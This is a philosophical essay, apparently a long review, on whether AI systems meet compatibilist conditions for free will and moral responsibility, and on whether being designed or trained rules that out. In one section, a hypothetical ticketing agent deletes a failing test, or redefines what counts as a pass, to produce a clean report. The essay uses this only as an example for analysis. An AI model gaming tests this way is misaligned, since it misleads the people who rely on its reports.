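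Asha, the girl whose parents explained why they didn't eat meat, can listen to a farmer at eighteen and change her mind. On Sripada's account, a basic concern she never chose, perhaps for fairness or for other people's approval, would still determine which of the farmer's arguments could persuade her. But she could change a great deal without replacing that concern, and the change could last without anyone retraining her.

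## A compatibilist test applied to AI systems

Butlin's account of agency leaves open whether any machine chooses freely. List proposes a test for this. He thinks a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there is more than one course of action it could take.
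- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

An adult who signs a contract in ordinary circumstances meets all three, but someone who signs it while drunk or under a compulsion does not. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of something to achieve or a ranking of outcomes. By these definitions, the theatre's agent could believe that row J has odd seat numbers without feeling anything.

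The conditions concern what a system can do now, and not how it came to be able to do it. If one cleaning robot learned from rewards and another learned by copying it, List would judge them alike, although Butlin counts only the first as an agent. For List, a machine acquires free will whenever it comes to meet the conditions, whether through training, ordinary programming or a stroke of lightning. It could also gain more free will later, because he allows that agency, choice and control all come in degrees. (Whether a designer's intentions could take that freedom away is a separate dispute.)

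### The intentional stance

To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List adapts a method from Dennett, who described several ways of predicting what something will do. Astronomers use physics to predict the motion of planets. People rely on a thing's design when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. A third way is to take the intentional stance, which means ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing and expecting it to act on them sensibly. If a man believes that the last train leaves at eleven and wants to sleep at home, his friends can predict that he will leave the party before then, without knowing anything about his neurons.

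Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. List worries that this makes agency depend on the observer. He treats success with the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. He also holds that we should ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so.

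List's example of a system that fails is a chess computer that considers every legal move and plays the one that scores highest on some measure. We can describe the computer as an agent choosing between options, but we can also describe it, without mentioning choices, as following a rule that takes each position on the board to exactly one next position. Since the second description works just as well and is arguably simpler, List says we shouldn't ascribe free will to the computer. A thermostat fails for the same reason, because we can describe what it does without saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer.

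The chess computer is a less clear case than the thermostat. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to write out the computer's rule position by position, so the practical way to state the rule is that the computer plays the highest-scoring move. List concedes in a footnote that this may reintroduce the language of choice. Someone playing against the computer would also do better to assume that it is trying to take her queen than to work through its calculations. The better explanation therefore seems to depend partly on who needs it and why.

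This matters for more complicated systems. List says that a system may qualify if it is too complex to explain in practice without referring to beliefs and desires. But an explanation that is infeasible today may be easy in ten years, and it would be strange if an agent lost its free will because someone had worked out how its network functions. List could answer that only our evidence would change. He could add that an explanation based on beliefs can still be better when a mechanical one is available, as it would be for people even if neuroscience were complete. That is a good answer, but it makes it harder to say why we should prefer the mechanical explanation for the chess computer.

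### How a deterministic system could have two options

List argues that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and desires already assumes that the agent has options. When political scientists explain someone's vote, they assume that she could have voted for several parties and that she chose one by comparing them. People ask similar questions about AI systems, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping.

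Such questions are weak evidence of choice, since engineers also ask why a bridge fell rather than stayed up. If a computer is deterministic, its complete state at any moment fixes everything it will do next unless something outside interferes, so it is hard to see how it could have a second option.

List's answer is that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose the theatre now lets its agent deal with customers as well as code. Two people have booked seat J7, and the agent can either refund one of them or move her to another seat. A micro-state is the complete state of the computer, down to the last digit. A macro-state is what the agent believes, wants and intends. Four micro-states are enough to show how the two levels can come apart:

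| Micro-state | Next micro-state | Macro-state |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | Knows about the double booking, undecided |
| B | D | Knows about the double booking, undecided |
| C | | Intends to refund her |
| D | | Intends to move her |

A and B differ only in a few digits that don't affect what the agent believes or wants. The computer always goes from A to C and from B to D, so at the micro-level there is only one possible future. But the macro-state "undecided" covers both A and B, so it can lead either to a refund or to a new seat. The agent is therefore indeterministic at the macro-level, although it is deterministic at the micro-level and nothing random has happened. List thinks the macro-level is the right one for asking what an agent can do, because beliefs and choices exist only at that level.

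List's reading of "able" falls between the strict and loose readings, because it holds the agent's beliefs and desires fixed but lets the digits vary. It seems to handle the case of Danielle, who could not want to touch a blond dog, well. Her aversion is part of her state of mind, and no version of that state leads her to pick up the blond puppy, so picking it up was not an option for her.

The same feature causes trouble in other cases. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else, but he says he could order a beer. He also thinks Martin Luther had a real choice when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church and reportedly said that he could "do no other", although Luther could have renounced it only by abandoning his values. If Luther's values belong to his macro-state, List has to say that renouncing was still possible given that state, however unlikely. Otherwise List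 is imagining a Luther with different values, which brings back the loose reading and its problem with Danielle.

An incompatibilist will object that the agent is never just "undecided". It is in A or in B, and if it is in A, only a refund can follow. Similarly, the top card of a shuffled pack could be any of 52 as far as the players know, but it is already the six of clubs. List can reply that his kind of openness isn't ignorance, because our best account of agents would describe them as having options even if we knew every digit. But the weather can also be open at a higher level of description and fixed at a lower one, and it makes no free choices. So macro-level openness cannot be enough for free choice, and compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether it is the right kind of openness.

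### Whether the agent's beliefs make the difference

Suppose the agent refunds a customer because it believes that she paid twice. On List's account, this belief is the "difference-making" cause of the refund if two statements are true:

1. If the agent had not believed that she paid twice, it would not have refunded her.
2. If the agent had believed this in other, similar circumstances, it would also have refunded her.

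The computer's exact micro-state usually fails the first of these tests. If one irrelevant digit had been different, the agent would have been in another micro-state and would still have refunded her. So the belief explains the refund better than the micro-state does, just as List's intention to vote "yes" is a better explanation of why he raises his arm than the precise pattern of activity in his brain.

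The theatre could check this by sending the agent 200 invented complaints that vary in tone, length and seat number. The records would show that the customer paid twice in half of the cases and once in the other half. If the agent refunds 97 of the customers who paid twice and 2 of those who paid once, its belief about the payment seems to control its decision. If it refunds 60 and 55, something else controls the decision, perhaps how angry the message sounds.

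List also cites research by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is evidence that models represent the world, but it doesn't show that the representations control what a model does. Researchers could test that by altering a representation and seeing whether the model acts differently.

The conditions of control and alternative possibilities can conflict. With the double booking, the agent's beliefs and desires left two outcomes open, so stray digits decided between them. The agent's intention then controlled what it did, but nothing it believed or wanted explains why it formed that intention rather than the other. Nina's choice about the greenhouse raised the same problem for Kane. List's view faces less of this problem because he doesn't need free choices to be evenly balanced. But the more completely an agent's reasons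 settle what it does, the less his four-state argument supports the claim that it had another option.

### Voyager, a drone and more recent agents

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some existing AI systems already have what he calls functional free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two examples: Voyager, a 2023 agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela concludes that both seem to meet all three conditions, and he thinks the same is broadly true of other current agents that use language models. In his view, we have to assume that they have free will to understand and predict what they do.

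Systems of this kind set themselves goals, make plans to reach them, and adjust the plans when something goes wrong. For example, an agent in Minecraft might set out to make an iron pickaxe, discover that it has no furnace for the ore, and go looking for stone to build one. If we know its goal, we can predict that it will stop looking for stone once it finds a furnace in an abandoned village.

The imaginary drone can only illustrate what the test implies. Voyager is better evidence, though its design explains some of its behavior without reference to desires. It makes plans, for example, because its developers gave it planning software. But we seem to need its desires to explain why it went looking for stone at one moment and not at another. Martela doesn't claim that these agents are conscious or have "physical" free will, meaning intentions that alter the physical chain of causes. List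 would rather drop the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will, and he doesn't think there is a greater kind at the level of physics.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gave language models moral dilemmas and then changed the circumstances, for example by adding a personal relationship or social pressure, or asked them to reconsider their decisions. The models ran at a "temperature" of zero, which removes the usual randomness from their choice of words, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Porter had predicted that the models would adjust their judgements, and counted it as a failure if they never did. They adjusted to both new information and inconsistencies in their own answers, and Porter concluded that they showed features of moral agency and of compatibilist free will.

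A model can pass this test too easily by changing its answer. Suppose it answers that a nurse should report a colleague for stealing medicine. If it changes that answer on learning that the colleague had permission to take the medicine, it is responding to a reason. If it changes the answer because the other nurses will be annoyed, it may only be giving in to social pressure. Fischer and Ravizza would look for a regular pattern in which good reasons change the answer and bad ones don't. Porter also expected the models to experience cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. A revised answer can show that a model detected a conflict, but not that it felt uncomfortable. Developers have since replaced the models of 2024. A judgement about an imaginary nurse also reveals little about what a system would do when acting for itself.

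When a more recent agent does something its developers didn't want, investigators may describe what it was trying to do, though they might mean this only as shorthand. To see whether they need such language, suppose the theatre's agent has to make a failing test pass and deletes the test instead of repairing the website. One explanation is that training rewarded whatever made tests pass. Another is that the agent wanted a clean report and believed deleting the test would produce one.

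These explanations are compatible, since the training could be why the agent wants a clean report. But the explanation that mentions the agent's aims makes further predictions. If the theatre protects the test from deletion, the agent should look for another way to get a clean report, such as changing what the test counts as a pass. If it believes a missing test will count as a failure, it should leave the test alone. If the agent behaves like this in many unfamiliar situations, ascribing aims to it will explain far more than listing its weights would, and by List's rule it would be a much better candidate for free will than the chess computer. If it only ever deletes tests, a crude habit from training would explain its behaviour just as well.

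### Inconsistent answers and waiting for instructions

Critics of the idea that language models have beliefs point out that a model may tell one person that a row has eighteen seats and another that the same row has twenty. The model may be what some researchers call a "stochastic parrot", which puts together likely words without representing anything. List answers with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, just as they help people plan a journey or play a board game. So a model could have acquired states that work like beliefs, even though it was trained only to predict text well. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely a question for experiments.

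An agent can hold a belief and still answer inconsistently. People also give different answers when a question is worded differently, and an agent that miscounts the seats in conversation might count them correctly whenever it sells tickets. But if small changes in wording also change what the agent does, it fails List's second test for control, because the same belief no longer leads to the same action in similar circumstances. An agent could pass this test for some beliefs and fail it for others, and so have free will in only some of its work.

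Another objection is that most AI systems do nothing until someone tells them to. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should see what they do as a collaboration between humans and robots, not as the systems acting on their own, because people start, supervise and manage it. List replies that a system can have free will while it is making choices and be dormant at other times, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and decides how to deal with threats nobody had listed in advance.

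List is right that waiting for instructions doesn't rule out free will. A locksmith who works only when customers ring still chooses how to open each door. But she could also refuse a job that looked like a burglary, or give up being a locksmith. Nyholm's objection is therefore stronger for a system that can only choose how to carry out a task than for one that can also decline it.

### Whether a convenient explanation is a true one

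A critic might accept that it is useful to talk about what an agent wants and still deny that it wants anything. Sailors can navigate by treating the sun as if it travelled around the earth. People who talk about what robots want may not mean it literally either. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, discusses other researchers' tentative suggestion that people's predictions don't depend on whether they think a robot's mental states are real. He argues that these beliefs deserve study in their own right. If the suggestion is correct, the success of such predictions can't show that the people making them believe robots have minds, let alone that robots have them.

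List gives two replies. One is that physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and a good explanation in terms of beliefs should count as evidence in the same way. The other is that a mechanical description doesn't make a higher-level one false. A computer really is running a spreadsheet even though electricity is flowing through its chips, and a person really does keep a promise even though neurons are firing in her brain.

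The second reply shows that an agent made of mechanisms could have real beliefs, but not that any particular agent has them. The strength of the first reply depends on how well other explanations account for the agent's behavior. A language model, for example, might only be imitating a character who wants a clean report. We would expect such a model to drop the aim if the text around it began to suggest a different character, but not an agent that really had the aim. An experiment could reveal this difference, though ordinary conversation rarely would.

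### Whether free will requires consciousness

List doesn't think a free agent has to be conscious. He imagines a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. It could have goals, options and control, and so have free will by his definition. A being could also have rich experiences without being able to choose or control anything. List grants that some philosophers think agency itself requires consciousness, but he prefers definitions that assume less.

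*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It distinguishes three levels. A system with functional autonomy, such as a self-driving car, pursues fixed goals without constant human help. A system with strong free will can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. A system with moral responsibility is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on reasons. It holds that revising ultimate goals requires phenomenal consciousness (felt experience) and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. According to the paper, no current AI system has more than functional autonomy.

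Some of their criticisms are wrong about List's view. They say he equates free will with access consciousness (the availability of information for reasoning and guiding action), but he doesn't define free will by consciousness of any kind. They also say he treats higher-level descriptions as mere summaries with no causal power, but his condition of causal control requires beliefs and intentions to make a difference to what happens.

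Their point about ultimate goals is more serious. An agent that could never question its goals would lack something many people associate with free will, and List doesn't require this ability. But the standard may be too high for humans. If Sripada is right that people come to value new things only because of what they already found rewarding, nobody fully revises their ultimate goals. Revising a goal also may not require feeling. An agent might give up a goal because it conflicts with several others, and the Tehran researchers would have to explain why that isn't revision in light of its values.

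Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, give the best argument for linking free will to feeling. They think an agent is free only if its choices matter to it, and that choices can matter only to an agent that can suffer when things go badly or enjoy it when they go well. A robot without experiences might rank its options, defend its plans and apologise for its mistakes, but on their view it wouldn't care how anything turned out.

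List could accept that nothing matters to such a robot and still say that it chooses. He thinks companies can meet his conditions too. A company can weigh up whether to close a factory and then close it, though few people think the company itself feels regret. Nahmias and colleagues could answer that its managers do, and that without anyone who cared, there would be only a procedure. The disagreement is then about whether a choice that matters to nobody can be free.

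Philosophers also disagree about whether moral responsibility requires felt experience. Neil Levy argues that it requires only access consciousness. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disagrees on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds. If Levy is right, a machine without felt experience could in principle be responsible for what it does, and not just free in List's thinner sense.

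### When people think robots are free

List wants his conditions to capture a commonsense understanding of free will, so what people say about robots matters. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) asked 179 adults to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, sees a man leave his wallet in a coffee shop. Some participants read that Sal returned it, and others read that he stole it. Some also read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions and consciously deliberate, while others read that they do none of these things.

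Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, whether Sal acted of his own free will. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the one without consciousness, and Sal's honesty made no difference. (The article labels 1 as strong agreement for this experiment, but interprets the results as if 6 were.) Since both versions of Sal behave identically, the difference in ratings seems to count against List's view.

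But the participants may have been unable to imagine deliberation without consciousness, and so thought that the unconscious Sal failed List's own conditions. They had read that he doesn't consciously deliberate, and they also tended to deny that he decided anything or controlled what he did. Of those who read about the unconscious machine, 73% agreed that it made sense to suppose it could behave just like a human, compared with 92% of those who read about the conscious one.

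Shepherd also tested 144 adults on a story about Jim, a man who can't consciously control his left hand. When Jim punched someone with his right hand, the average rating for free will was above 5, whether he was normally violent or peaceful. When the punch came from his left hand, the average was below 3 in both cases. So people cared much more about conscious control than about whether the punch fitted his values. But some of them may have thought that the hand threw the punch and Jim didn't act at all.

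Nahmias and colleagues found a weaker effect of consciousness. In their first study, they analysed answers from 324 students, who ascribed less free will to humanlike robots than to humans who behaved the same way. In a second study, with 278 students, some read that the robots had conscious experiences and others that they only appeared to. The first group ascribed somewhat more free will to the robots, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and they didn't hold the robots more responsible.

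The difference in how much free will students attributed to the robots seemed to depend on emotions. Students who thought the robots could feel emotions such as guilt, pride or sadness also thought the robots were freer, while believing that robots could experience smells or sounds made no separate difference. This fits the view that free agents have to care about what they do. But the researchers measured beliefs about emotions and free will in the same questionnaire and didn't vary the emotions independently, so students may have been more willing to attribute guilt to the robots because they already thought of them as free.

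Both studies also compared robots that learned from experience with robots whose makers had programmed everything in advance. This made no discernible difference to how free or responsible the students thought the robots were. If the result holds up, ordinary people agree with List that it doesn't matter how a machine acquired its abilities. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may instead be picturing all robots as programmed, even after reading a few sentences about learning.

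Agency plays a larger role in other studies. In one by Bryce Huebner, described in Scientific American, people were willing to say that a humanlike robot believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. The participants separated belief from feeling much as List does. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more as they judge humans when they see more agency in them, but not when they see more capacity for experience. That study concerned moral judgements in general, not free will. List also cites a survey of only 25 people, which suggests that the public doesn't ascribe free will to AI systems.

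These findings make it doubtful that List has captured everything people mean by free will. They don't show that free will requires consciousness, because people could be wrong about that, and nearly all the participants were judging machines they had only read about.

### Free will without moral responsibility

For List, saying that something has free will describes what it can do and explains how it behaves, while holding it morally responsible is a judgement about what it deserves or what others may demand of it. He thinks responsibility requires both free will and moral agency, which includes the ability to think in moral terms. List thinks great apes plausibly have free will, because they probably have goals, options and control, but they largely lack the ability to think in moral terms.

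This makes List's notion of free will less demanding than one that defines it as the control needed for responsibility. When Daniel drove too fast and never noticed cyclists, he already had aims, he could have slowed down, and he controlled the car. On List's view, he had free will before his year of practice, and the practice gave him a better grasp of moral reasons. For Fischer and Ravizza, that grasp is part of the control needed for responsibility. A machine could therefore pass List's test and still lack what many other compatibilists require.

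Martela likewise says that free will isn't enough for responsibility, but he thinks it brings AI systems a step closer to it. In the Aalto University article, he warns that an AI system has no moral compass unless someone gives it one, and that the more freedom it has, the more it needs one from the start. He says developers pass on their own moral convictions when they teach a system how to behave, so he wants them to know enough moral philosophy to teach it well. He also says that responsibility may move from the developer to the system.

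The Tehran researchers fear that if people accept List's view, developers will say that the system made the decision and the developers did not. But if the theatre's agent cheats a customer out of a refund, its having free will in List's sense wouldn't show that it understood it was wronging her, and so wouldn't make it responsible. Even if the agent were responsible, the people who gave it access to her money could be fully responsible too.

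## Whether being designed and trained rules out free will

According to some philosophers, a machine could pass List's test today and still not be responsible for anything it did, because designing an agent is too much like manipulating one.

### Engineering as manipulation

Most arguments against holding robots responsible name something that robots lack, such as emotions or the ability to reflect on their own desires, and engineers reply that they will add it to later models. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) instead imagine a robot that already has such capacities. It is conscious, has feelings, examines its values and keeps the ones it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that it may still not be responsible for what it does, because it matters how it acquired these capacities.

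They rely on an early version of Mele's story about Beth. Here she is a philosopher who values many things above philosophy, while her colleague Ann happily works twelve hours a day. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values. Afterwards Beth works as hard as Ann does, enjoys it and approves of her new life. Mele says that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, and that Beth isn't, although their minds now work alike. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots roughly as follows:

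1. An agent is morally responsible for what it does only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous when it acts from a compelled value, meaning one that it cannot get rid of and did not arrange to have.
3. A robot must get at least one value from its makers, such as a reward function to maximise, because otherwise it would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn.
4. The robot cannot get rid of this value.
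5. The value guides what the robot learns, and therefore what it later does.
6. So the robot is not morally responsible for what it does.

One might object that the dean destroyed Beth's old values, whereas a new robot has none to destroy. But Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. The devil overrides nothing, and Mele still counts the values as compelled if the agent can't shed them. (Athena, his magically created adult, can shed any of hers at once.)

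People are also products of genes and upbringing, so the argument may seem to rule out free will in people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, not whether something outside the agent determined its character. They describe a man whose tyrannical father brings him up to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, but after a couple of years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he has valued and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could even imagine this story about a robot.

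The soldier is a weaker example than he seems. He changed because killing made him uneasy, but he had not chosen to feel that way about killing, and perhaps he could not have stopped if he had tried. So he may have shed the values his father taught him only with the help of a concern he could not shed. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot say that such concerns are harmless because nobody planned them, since they accept Mele's view that a compelled value need not come from another agent. Read strictly, step 2 threatens human responsibility too. They could require only that an agent be able to shed most of its values, but then a robot with one fixed value and many revisable ones might meet the requirement.

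It is also doubtful that a reward function is one of the robot's values. Hakli and Mäkelä count it as one by taking the intentional stance. But developers use the reward function to train an agent like the theatre's, and the agent may no longer have one when it is repairing the website. It has the tendencies it acquired in training, which can differ from what the reward favoured, as they did in the robot that kept searching under tables.

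Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the agent can't shed those tendencies either. That is largely true if its weights are fixed. It might reason its way out of a trained attitude during one job, but it would start the next job with the same attitude unless it kept a note.

Some philosophers have suggested that people and machines working together can form a "hybrid" agent, and that the machine then carries a share of the responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't share responsibility as part of a hybrid agent either.

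### How weak a design would have to be

People also design companies, and many philosophers think that companies can be responsible for what they do. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) asks whether machines could be responsible in the same way. He grants that a machine could aim at things and know what harm is, but he doubts that it could have enough control over its choices.

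Courtenage separates the range of things someone can choose from the ability to choose. Suppose a man has secretly arranged things so that Rosa can only harm her cousin today, though she can pick how. If she was already planning to spread a rumour about the cousin, she is to blame for spreading it, because she did what she wanted. But if the man has altered her beliefs and desires so that she can't conceive of doing anything else, she isn't to blame, even though nothing stands in her way. Kane calls this kind of manipulation covert nonconstraining control.

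Courtenage thinks that designers do to a machine what the man does to Rosa in the second case. They settle what the machine will believe and want, in order to reach a goal of their own. He adds that List's approach could never reveal this, because it relies on how a system behaves, and manipulation of this kind does not show in behaviour.

Being designed does not rule out free will for a company, because its founders did not design the wills of its human members. If the directors come to care about rivers, for example, they can change the company's policy on waste. Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent, and a company's founders have only partial control over it. Hakli and Mäkelä, by contrast, think it is unfair to hold a company responsible in its own right, because its members control what it values and does.

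Courtenage argues that designers keep their control over a machine even if it acts on random numbers or can rewrite its own code. A woman who rolls a die to decide whom to hurt is responsible for the result because she chose to roll it. A machine, however, follows a random number because it was designed to, and its design also fixes the options the number selects from. A machine that can rewrite its own code would still have to judge its design by standards that came from that design, which Courtenage says leads to an infinite regress of manipulation.

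This reply about rewriting code has the same structure as Strawson's Basic Argument, so if the regress means that no machine is responsible for what it does, it also means that a girl who revises her values isn't responsible for what she does. Courtenage must therefore say that her parents influenced her less than a designer influences a machine. He takes this possibility seriously, and mentions the philosopher Michael Garnett's view that other people's influence is compatible with freedom below some threshold.

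A machine's design might stay below such a threshold too. Courtenage imagines a robot whose makers give it only a definition of happiness and the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself. The robot learns the rest from people who seem happy. He thinks this might leave it enough freedom to be responsible, but he doesn't say where the threshold lies or how to measure it.

He also says that a design that did not constrain a machine would be worthless to its makers, because they could not be sure of reaching their goal. This is more true of a lift than of a language model. Developers regularly train systems without being able to guarantee what they will do, and people still find those systems useful.

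### What designers would have to do

Philosophers argued about designed agents before they began to discuss robots. They used the cases of Ernie, whose zygote a goddess assembled, and Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) uses that debate to judge whether artificial agents could be responsible.

Gudmunsen says that someone designs a system by intentionally creating or modifying something physical so that it has a function. An agent counts as designed only if that function explains a good deal of what it does. A scientist who altered one gene to protect a child from cancer would not have designed the child, because that protection would explain very little of the child's behaviour. Dogs are a borderline case because people have bred them for particular work over many generations. Gudmunsen thinks all artificial systems are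 designed in this sense, however much they learn.

Hakli and Mäkelä defend their argument by pointing out that they are compatibilists, so they don't object to determinism as such. Gudmunsen replies that many compatibilists think designed agents are responsible, and that Hakli and Mäkelä still have to show what distinguishes a designed robot from an ordinary person. The answers philosophers have given would require very different things of a designer.

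Structuralists such as Frankfurt and Gary Watson place the lightest restrictions on how an agent is made. Watson says that when a designed agent isn't free, it is because its design failed to give it the right features, not because it had a designer. On Frankfurt's view, an agent that carried out every instruction without caring which of its desires moved it would be a wanton, and so would lack free will. But an artificial butler whose makers gave it a wholehearted wish to serve could be free, which many people find hard to accept.

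Fischer thinks the timing of the interference matters. Neuroscientists who steer the adult Plum replace his own way of reasoning, but if they program him at the beginning of his life, the reasoning they give him can still be his own. So Fischer could allow for responsible machines, but his and Ravizza's condition on taking responsibility would restrict how they are made. Engineers could not simply install the belief that people may fairly blame the machine, because the machine would have to learn this from how others responded to it. A model that had only absorbed the sentence "I am responsible for my actions" from its training would not meet this condition, and neither would Swampman on his first morning.

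Mele's work supports Hakli and Mäkelä less clearly than they suggest. In later writing that Gudmunsen quotes, Mele says that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible. He can say this while condemning the devil, because Diana made a zygote that grew into a man with great self-control, whereas the devil installed values that the agent could never shed. If Mele is right about both, designers would have to let an agent revise the values it starts with and avoid overwriting its character once it had become responsible for that character.

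Other compatibilists look for something in Ernie's past that makes him less free than an ordinary person. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias define the causal source of an action as the factor whose presence or absence most reliably goes with the action across different circumstances. When a woman travels home, the source is normally her decision to go, since she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. A flat tyre could have delayed her, but it would have been a less reliable cause. On their account, the source of Ernie's action is Diana's plan.

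This test can give different results for different actions. Suppose developers train the theatre's agent never to give out a customer's address. Nothing it learns about a particular caller changes its answer, but if the developers had wanted it to give out addresses, it would. Their decision is probably the source of each refusal. Suppose they also train it to treat customers fairly, and it refunds a woman after learning that a broken lift kept her from her seat. The developers helped cause the refund, but it depends closely on what the agent found out and concluded, so the agent's own reasoning is a better candidate for the source.

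According to Gudmunsen, an agent can be responsible in general even if other agents are the source of a few of the things it does. An artificial agent could therefore be responsible in general if its developers imposed some firm rules, but not if they were the source of most of its behaviour.

Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that some outside sources of an action don't excuse the person who acts. If a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, the pothole might turn out to be the causal source, but the driver would still be to blame. Robyn Repko Waller's account avoids this problem by requiring the outside source to be another agent who intends the action and brings it about. Developers could then shape an agent's general character without ruling out its free will, as long as they did not intend its particular actions.

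Gudmunsen doubts that manipulation has to be intended. Suppose Diana needs to place Ernie's zygote in Mary, and foresees that this will cause Mary to do something twenty years later. Diana regards this as a side effect and doesn't want it to happen, but she still seems to have manipulated Mary. He therefore proposes that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it, whether or not anyone intended it. A pothole can't undermine autonomy in this way, because it isn't an agent.

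On this proposal, people are mostly free even though others influence them, because most of what they do comes from their own reasoning, evolution and chance. Gudmunsen gives the example of the human craving for sugar and salt, which nobody designed. He thinks artificial agents usually lack this protection, and that the most promising way to make a responsible one is to let it evolve.

It is hard to see why evolved desires would threaten free will less than designed ones. Suppose two women have equally strong cravings for sugar, but one inherited hers and the other got hers from an engineer who altered her as an embryo. Neither chose her craving, and both find it equally difficult to walk past a bakery. Gudmunsen's proposal explains why we might resent the engineer, but not how the first woman has more control over what she eats.

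### Manipulating someone who doesn't exist yet

Some philosophers object to designing persons because of what the designer does, rather than what the designed person lacks. Gudmunsen discusses Bartek Chomanski's example of artificial servants whose programmers make serving people their deepest source of fulfilment. The servants can reflect on their desires, but even a determined one would probably not choose another career. Chomanski thinks the programmers act manipulatively because they limit the servants' choices to suit themselves and ignore the servants' ability to reason.

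Maciej Musiał goes further and says that intentionally designing artificial persons is "unavoidably manipulative", because designers cannot respect the rational capacities of the persons they design. Presumably this is because nobody can consult a person, or offer her reasons, before she exists. Yet he and Chomanski allow that artificial servants could be autonomous, because they assume autonomy doesn't depend on history. So programmers might act wrongly in making a servant who is nevertheless free. Similarly, parents who had a child only to get an heir for the family business might be acting badly, but the child could still grow up to choose freely.

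Gudmunsen also cites Musiał to support the idea that leaving traits to chance does not undermine autonomy. For example, a company might choose an artificial person's goals and temperament by lottery. It could then deny that it had picked her character to serve its own interests, which might clear it of manipulation. But if the lottery made her timid, she would have had no more control over this than if an engineer had made her timid on purpose.

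### A robot that asks for its freedom

Cyr thinks that having a maker doesn't set an artificial agent apart from anyone else. He discusses Andrew, a household robot in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" who goes to court to become legally free. Andrew tells the judge that if he were free he might do no more than he does already, but would do it "with greater joy". The judge rules that nobody has the right to deny freedom to a mind that can understand it and want it.

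Cyr acknowledges that a court can't give anyone free will. But Andrew not only wants to perform certain tasks, he also cares about what moves him to perform them, and Cyr takes this as a sign that Andrew meets Frankfurt's conditions. Andrew's makers gave him his first desires, but Cyr defends Andrew's freedom the same way he defended Beth's, by pointing out that children don't choose their starting characters either.

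One could conclude instead that neither Andrew nor a child is ever free. Cyr answers that this would bring back Strawson's regress, and that we should reject a requirement that nothing with a beginning could meet. That won't convince a sceptic, but it is a good reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, who want to excuse robots while still holding people responsible.

Cyr thinks that beginners have only a little freedom. A child becomes freer by keeping some of the traits she started with and working to change others, and Andrew has had years to do the same while serving a family before he goes to court. A language model whose weights stay fixed can't make lasting changes to its character, except through whatever notes it keeps. On Cyr's view, it might therefore remain about as free as a beginner, however sophisticated its reasoning was from the start.

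### What the maker loses

Learning makes a machine harder for its makers to predict. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this creates a responsibility gap, because the makers may not have enough control over the machine's actions to be fairly blamed for them. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* describes the same problem. Responsibility traditionally requires control and knowledge, but programmers often can't predict what their system will do once it has learned. There may not even be a group of people who together have the required control and knowledge.

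This is hard to reconcile with the comparison between engineering and brainwashing. The dean got exactly the hard-working philosopher he wanted. If Beth had woken up with a passion for sailing instead, he would hardly have controlled her. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a value can be compelled even if nobody foresaw it, but then their argument no longer depends on a manipulator, and the comparison with ordinary human development becomes harder to reject.

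A machine doesn't necessarily gain the control its makers lose. When a lorry's brakes fail on a hill, the driver loses control and the lorry doesn't gain any. Whether a machine has gained control depends on what now explains its behaviour.

Suppose the theatre's agent does two things its developers didn't foresee. Because of an accident in its training data, it gives refunds more readily to people who write in capital letters. It also notices that deaf customers can't use the telephone line for changing seats, and starts offering them the same service by email. Only the second behaviour gives any support to the idea that the agent controls what it does. Writing in capital letters has no bearing on whether a customer deserves a refund, but the agent offers the email service for a good reason, and might stop if it learned that the telephone line had a text service.

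So unpredictability is a poor measure of freedom. A developer might be able to predict that a well-trained agent will return an overpayment, just as a friend can predict that an honest woman will return a wallet. If the agent returns the money because it recognises that the customer is owed it, its predictability does not reduce its control. An agent that returned overpayments at random would be harder to predict but would have less control over what it did.

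### Whether post-training resembles brainwashing

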